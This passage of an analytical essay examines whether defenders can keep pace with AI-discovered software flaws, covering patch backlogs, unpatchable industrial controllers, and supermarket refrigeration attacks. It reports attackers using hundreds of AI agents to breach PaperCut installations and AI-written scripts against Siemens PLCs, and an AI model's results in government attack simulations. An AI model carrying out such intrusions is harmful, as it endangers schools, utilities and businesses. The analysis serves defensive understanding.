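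The 43-day median probably understates the wait, because it presumably covers only completed repairs. If organizations fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws, they can't have repaired half of them by day 43. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) also shows that patching was falling behind before the jump in discoveries, since it covers incidents only up to October 31, 2025, about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

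Qualys, the security company that supplied Verizon with repair records, published more detail in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which counts each flaw on each machine as one instance. It reports that KEV instances rose 78 percent, from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025. These totals include repaired instances. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35 percent of its instances were still open, up from 27 percent the year before. Repairs made before CISA listed the flaw rose 30 percent, to 63.7 million, but their share of all instances fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent.

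Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit. Verizon suggested, more cautiously, that the data "might be an initial measurement" of a "speed of light", or maximum speed, for repair, since even the best organizations fix only 30 to 40 percent of KEV instances in the first week. Alex Pinto, the study's lead author, goes further in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, calling faster patching "impossible".

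Abbasi's own percentages suggest instead that repair capacity grew quickly but the load grew faster. They imply that defenders closed about 216 million instances within four weeks in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025, an increase of nearly 60 percent, while the number still open after four weeks rose from about 80 million to 184 million. Some of the growth in both may come from Qualys scanning more machines, but Abbasi gives no figures for that. One bad year after two years of improvement is weak evidence of any limit. Abbasi proposes automated repair as the remedy, which Qualys sells.

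Tod Beardsley, who used to run a vulnerability-response section at CISA, accepts that organizations can't patch everything and advises them to choose better which flaws to patch. Writing for the security company runZero (2026), he notes that 31 percent of the breaches in Verizon's study began with an exploited flaw. The rest began in other ways, such as deceptive emails and stolen passwords, so an organization that installed every patch would still have to defend against those.

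### Whether attackers arrive before the patch

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, measures how quickly attackers exploit flaws, counting from the release of the patch rather than from disclosure. The mean time to exploit was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that it had fallen to minus seven days by 2025, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

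The 50-day gap between Mandiant's mean of minus seven days and Verizon's 43 does not measure how long organizations are exposed, partly because a few early attacks can pull a mean far down. If attackers first use nine flaws ten days after their patches come out and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch, the mean is minus seven days, yet a defender who patches within a week is in time for nine of the ten. The two figures also have different starting points, since Mandiant counts from the patch's release and Verizon from an organization's detection of the flaw on its own systems. And Mandiant records the first attack on anyone, which may come months before an attack on a particular hospital or may be the only attack.

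A patch that comes too late for the first victim can still protect later ones. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups of attackers used before a patch existed. Three more groups began using it after the patches came out in July 2025.

In a similar case, PaperCut, which makes printer management software, released emergency patches on August 27, 2026, for two flaws that attackers were already using, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026). According to a reconstruction by GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors attacks across the internet, a probably Russian-speaking attacker started work with AI tools four days later and broke into a first victim in just under four hours. The next day the attacker set hundreds of AI agents, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to work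 through a list of targets, and they got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. By the end of September 2 the attacker had broken into at least 440 installations in 48 countries, nearly half of them in education. GreyNoise could name 395 of the organizations that ran them.

An organization that installed the patch within four days would have escaped this campaign, while one that took 43 days would have been exposed throughout. runZero notes that CISA's directive BOD 26-04 introduces three-day repair deadlines. That would have been fast enough here, but CISA's directives bind US federal agencies, not schools.

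The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organizations, taking between five and 144 minutes each time. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary precautions still help, and reports that a traffic filter run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped the attacker in at least one case. But the low count is weak evidence that precautions help, because the attacker had not yet followed up on every break-in.

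### Whether AI can shorten the wait

AI can already write patches in large numbers, as the 2,100 fixes show. It is less clear whether it can test and install them safely. In the Hack The Box contests, more than half of the defending agents that patched a flaw also interrupted a service, though they ran on an older model. Schneier doubts that AI will repair flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair takes more testing and a better understanding of the whole system. He also argues that license agreements would have to change before customers could let AI agents repair the programs they buy, because software suppliers decide when patches come out.

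Schneier suggests that if AI can't reliably repair old software, it could instead inspect incoming data and block attacks before they reach the flawed program. Cloudflare's filter did something similar in the PaperCut campaign. Blocking gives defenders more time but doesn't remove the flaw, so an attacker who gets around the filter can still exploit it.

For the backlog to become permanent, flaws would have to keep arriving faster than the slowest step in repair can handle them. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a week and writes 1,000 patches, but people can approve only 50. Better models would find more flaws, but repairs would stay at 50 a week and the backlog would grow faster. If suppliers and customers let software test and approve patches, better models would speed up repair as well as discovery. Much of the case for a permanent backlog therefore depends on people continuing to insist on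 approving each patch. They insist because bad patches break machines, but that reason weakens if automated patches prove reliable.

Even a permanent backlog could be tolerable if defenders repair the most serious flaws first. Suppose 20 of the 100 flaws that arrive each month are serious, and the team that can repair 80 always starts with those. It repairs the serious flaws with little delay, and only minor ones accumulate. This approach fails if the team can't tell which flaws are serious, and Claude and the maintainers disagreed about the severity of at least 40 percent of the flaws both had rated. It also fails if AI lets attackers combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

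## Systems that cannot be patched or replaced quickly

Patching the most serious flaws first works only if those flaws can be patched. For much old or specialized equipment, no patch exists, or the owner can't install it soon. The problem is common in operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical systems such as pumps, power grids and production lines. Owners may keep these machines for decades, and a bad update can stop a factory.

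### Four obstacles to a repair

Some products stop getting patches because their maker has closed or ended support. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. The fix was simple, and web server operators installed it quickly. But OpenSSL was also built into firewalls and industrial control systems, whose owners had to wait for each maker to rebuild and test its own product. Murphy and Stone write in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that this took weeks, and that it never happened where the maker had gone out of business. Danfoss, a Danish maker of cooling equipment, is still in business but has ended support for four older lines of refrigeration controllers.

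In other cases a patch exists, but installing it requires a shutdown or a new safety approval. If a chemical plant stops for maintenance only once a year, a patch released a week after the stop can't be installed for almost twelve months. If the software controls an emergency shutdown system, engineers may also have to prove again that the system is safe.

Some devices cannot be updated, so their flaws remain until someone replaces them. A cheap sensor, for example, may store its program in memory that only the factory can write, or may not have room for a longer program with extra checks.

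A system can work exactly as designed and still accept commands from anyone who reaches it. The usual form of Modbus, a language for industrial controllers that dates from 1979, has no way to check who is giving a command. This is part of its design, not a programming mistake that a patch could correct. Unit 42's *FrostyGoop's Zoom-In* describes how attackers in early 2024 used malicious software that sends Modbus commands to disrupt heating for more than 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine.

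Insecure design is the skeptics' strongest case. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers run out of zero-days once defenders have found every flaw. But a controller that executes every command it receives has no hidden flaw to find, and both sides already know its weakness. Searching harder and patching faster would not change how the controller behaves. Attackers still have to reach it, and they often go through office computers, routers or remote-access programs, where defenders can find and patch flaws. Better patching therefore helps keep intruders out, but it doesn't limit what they can do once they get in.

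### Evidence from industrial networks

Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial networks, reviews the field every year. Dragos (2026) found that 26 percent of the 2025 advisories warning owners about flaws came with no patch or other remedy from the maker. The share of machines that cannot be fixed may be different. Dragos also judged that only 2 percent of the flaws needed immediate action. *Launched* (2026), Dragos' summary of the same review, uses slightly different figures and says owners could leave 71 percent until the next maintenance stop or protect the device in some other way, and could ignore 27 percent.

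The small number of urgent flaws understates the danger because it leaves out the risk from the design itself. If a controller already accepts commands from anyone who can reach it, one more flaw gives an attacker very little, and an engineer can reasonably leave that flaw unpatched.

Many owners would also fail to notice an intruder. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) puts the share of OT networks with "visibility" at 30 percent and reports adequate monitoring in 46 percent of the company's own assessments. These figures may measure different things, and organizations that pay for an assessment are probably more careful than most.

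In August 2026 five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI against this kind of equipment. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A), concerns Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that switch motors, valves and pumps. The agencies say attackers look for controllers exposed to the internet and use AI to write attack scripts, which they disguise as ordinary monitoring tools. The targets include energy, water, food and chemical companies. The agencies believe the attackers are exploring and practicing so they can cause disruption later.

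The agencies also write that AI has "dramatically" reduced the skill and time needed for such attacks, but they give no measurements. Some of the weaknesses in the advisory come from insecure design, but many are ordinary ones. The security company Tenable writes in *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), "There is no single patch, because there is no single flaw." The agencies tell owners to install patches for known flaws, set passwords and take the controllers off the internet.

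Models have quickly become better at attacking industrial targets. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on an industrial site in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models. The Decoder reported that the model got stuck in the site's office network and never reached the industrial machines, so its failure was not evidence that the machines themselves would have stopped it. A month later, a newer version completed the test in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute's April simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made them easier to attack than a well-guarded plant, though many real plants are not well guarded if Dragos is right about monitoring.

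### The attacks on supermarket refrigerators

On October 11, 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets and misused the defrost function, which normally melts ice on the cooling coils. Some units reached 50°C, food spoiled, and fires reportedly broke out at several stores. *AI Finds Refrigeration Flaws in Hours as Known Vulnerabilities Leave Supermarkets Exposed* (Security Buzz, 2026) counts at least 350 affected stores, while *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the number at roughly 700. A second wave hit more than 100 stores in Belgium, Sweden, Ireland and elsewhere on November 2, according to *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return* (Kovacs, 2026).

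The attacks are better evidence about old equipment than about AI. By late October investigators had not established how the attackers got in, and Security Buzz discusses AI only when describing a separate experiment. The security company Finite State gave an AI tool the compiled software of a Danfoss controller without telling it what to look for. Within hours the tool found two of the three flaws researchers had already disclosed.

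Danfoss said that most of its affected controllers were either models that no longer received updates or newer ones running outdated software, according to *France*, an Infosecurity Magazine article (Poireault, 2026). Owners of the unsupported models could only replace or isolate them, while owners of the newer ones could have installed patches that Danfoss released in 2025.

Those patches might not have kept the attackers out for long. In November a researcher at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue examined the latest software for the newer controller by hand and found six previously unknown flaws in less than an hour. Each could let an attacker run programs on the device without logging in. Midnight Blue's *Don't bother patching* advises owners to spend their limited staff time on taking the controllers off the public internet.

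### Why an advantage for leading firms may not spread

Murphy and Stone begin their argument about trailing-edge organizations with the point that many organizations with weak security have escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce. Criminals attack when they expect to take in more than they spend. If breaking into a small manufacturer costs $5,000 in expert time and brings in $2,000 on average, no criminal will try it, however weak the defenses are. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the manufacturer becomes a profitable target without having changed anything. The PaperCut campaign, which hit many schools, fits this account.

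Attackers benefit as soon as they can use a capable model. Before a trailing-edge organization can benefit, it has to buy defensive tools, adapt them to its mix of machines, and find people to run them when security staff are already in short supply. In a UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

Even a large company can take years to change. An audit at the credit agency Equifax recommended automated patching and a complete inventory of its machines. Equifax had not carried out the recommendations by 2017, when attackers got into an old part of its systems through an application that staff had missed while patching. The attackers took records on about 148 million Americans. Murphy and Stone think an AI inventory tool might have found the application, but Equifax would have had to install the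 tool first.

They also observe that companies tend to spend on security only after an attack. The refrigerator attacks are a small test of this. Poireault reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted the Danfoss control panels that anyone could reach online. In France the number fell from 1,825 on the day of the attack to 537 three days later, a drop of 71 percent. In other countries it fell from 1,166 to 966, or 17 percent (the article reverses the two counts, but its totals show the right order). Owners outside France had almost three more weeks before the second wave. It caused trouble in seven European countries, according to Move the Needle's *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026).

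Defenders at Google or a large bank could therefore gain an advantage while most organizations remain exposed. Some of that advantage will spread, because weaker organizations use the leading firms' products and receive their patches. A county office can move its email to a cloud company that installs patches for it, but it cannot do the same with its water pumps. Murphy and Stone expect defenders eventually to gain "a decisive advantage" in spotting intruders and AI to reduce the number of bugs in new code. Their argument supports the view that the transition will be long and that some organizations will complete it much later than others, but it gives little support to the claim that defenders will never catch up.

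### How long replacement takes

Suppose a type of controller lasts 20 years, the ages of those in use are evenly spread, and every new one is secure. One in twenty of today's controllers reaches the end of its life each year, so half are still running after ten years, a quarter after fifteen and none after twenty.

The insecure machines last much longer if owners replace only what breaks. If a random 5 percent of machines fail each year, 60 percent of today's machines remain after ten years, 36 percent after twenty and 5 percent after sixty.

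Owners can replace old equipment sooner by paying more each year. A water utility with 200 controllers that cost $10,000 each would normally replace ten a year, for $100,000. If it replaced twenty a year, starting with the oldest, it would spend $200,000 a year, finish in ten years instead of twenty, and retire controllers an average of five years early. Replacing them all at once would cost $2 million.

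These calculations start from the day when makers sell only secure equipment. If that takes another five years, the last insecure controller with a 20-year life retires in 25 years. If it never happens, replacing old equipment does not help. Midnight Blue found six flaws in an hour in the refrigeration controller that Danfoss still supports, so a supermarket that had replaced an older model with it would still have had an easy target on its network.

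### Protecting equipment that stays

Disconnecting a device from the internet can be much faster than patching or replacing it. After the October attack, the number of exposed Danfoss panels in France fell by about 70 percent among patched and unpatched versions alike. Censys concluded that owners were taking the controllers offline rather than updating them, and called this "probably the best choice." Disconnecting also protects controllers with an insecure design, because attackers can no longer send them commands over the internet.

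But complete isolation is often impractical. Supermarkets depend on outside technicians who monitor the refrigerators remotely, and Midnight Blue notes that cutting off their access can breach service contracts or insurance conditions. The firm suggests limiting access to a list of approved addresses or requiring a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that needs a login. But stolen credentials for VPNs or similar gateways played a part in 73 percent of all the incidents Dragos has investigated, and Dragos found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81 percent of its assessments. Still, a company can change a stolen password in minutes rather than the years it may take to get a new controller.

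Another option is to filter traffic before it reaches the old device. A filter can accept commands only from the engineers' own computers, which partly makes up for the check missing from the device's design, but it fails if an attacker takes over one of those computers. Dragos observed one group take over engineers' workstations at US pipeline operators and use them to study which conditions would shut the process down. For some connections, the US agencies also recommend one-way gateways, which let readings out of the plant and nothing in.

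AI might also rewrite the old software. Murphy and Stone wrote in 2025 that leading models were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code, but models have improved greatly since then. Finite State's experiment is encouraging because its tool worked from compiled software alone, which may be all that is left after a manufacturer closes. But replacing a program is harder than finding a flaw in it. Someone must test the new version on the physical equipment, and many devices accept only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Making devices check who sent a command is harder still, because every machine that sends commands must change too.

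Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that engineers should limit the damage a successful attacker can do. He agrees with the skeptics that defenders may be unable to stay ahead in the digital contest, and he expects that contest to continue indefinitely. He proposes that operators identify the functions that must not fail, trace how each one works, and redesign the system so that no digital command can cause the worst outcome. In a freezer, for example, a simple thermostat wired into the heater's power supply could cut the heat at 10°C regardless of the controller's signals. An attacker could still spoil the food by stopping the cooling, but could not use the heater to bring the freezer to 50°C.

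This is the best reply to the argument from insecure design, because it works even if attackers never lose their advantage. It suits physical dangers better than data theft, since a device such as a thermostat could not have protected Equifax's records. Steffenson argues that a one-time redesign is becoming competitive in cost with ever-growing security budgets, but he gives no figures. He also concedes that operators have strong short-term reasons to keep everything connected.

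### Whether "cannot" means impossible, slow or unaffordable

Some devices cannot be rewritten, such as a sensor that could only be programmed at the factory, but the plant's owner can usually replace the device, disconnect it or add a mechanical safeguard. Shutdowns and safety approvals slow repairs but do not prevent them. Where the manufacturer no longer exists or the design is insecure, the main obstacle is usually money. A large power company can spread the cost over a decade, while a small water utility may be unable to pay at all.

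Progress in AI may make a new controller cheaper to design, but someone still has to buy it and send a technician to install it. Murphy and Stone propose that governments subsidize security services for small organizations and let people sue companies that carelessly lose their data. The subsidies would help a water utility find its exposed controllers, though not necessarily replace them, and the right to sue would do little for a utility whose main risk is a damaged pump. Without money for equipment, such a utility could remain exposed long after better-funded organizations are safe. The exposure would be permanent only if makers kept selling insecure controllers and owners kept connecting them without safeguards. Both practices are common today, but customers, insurers and regulators can change them.
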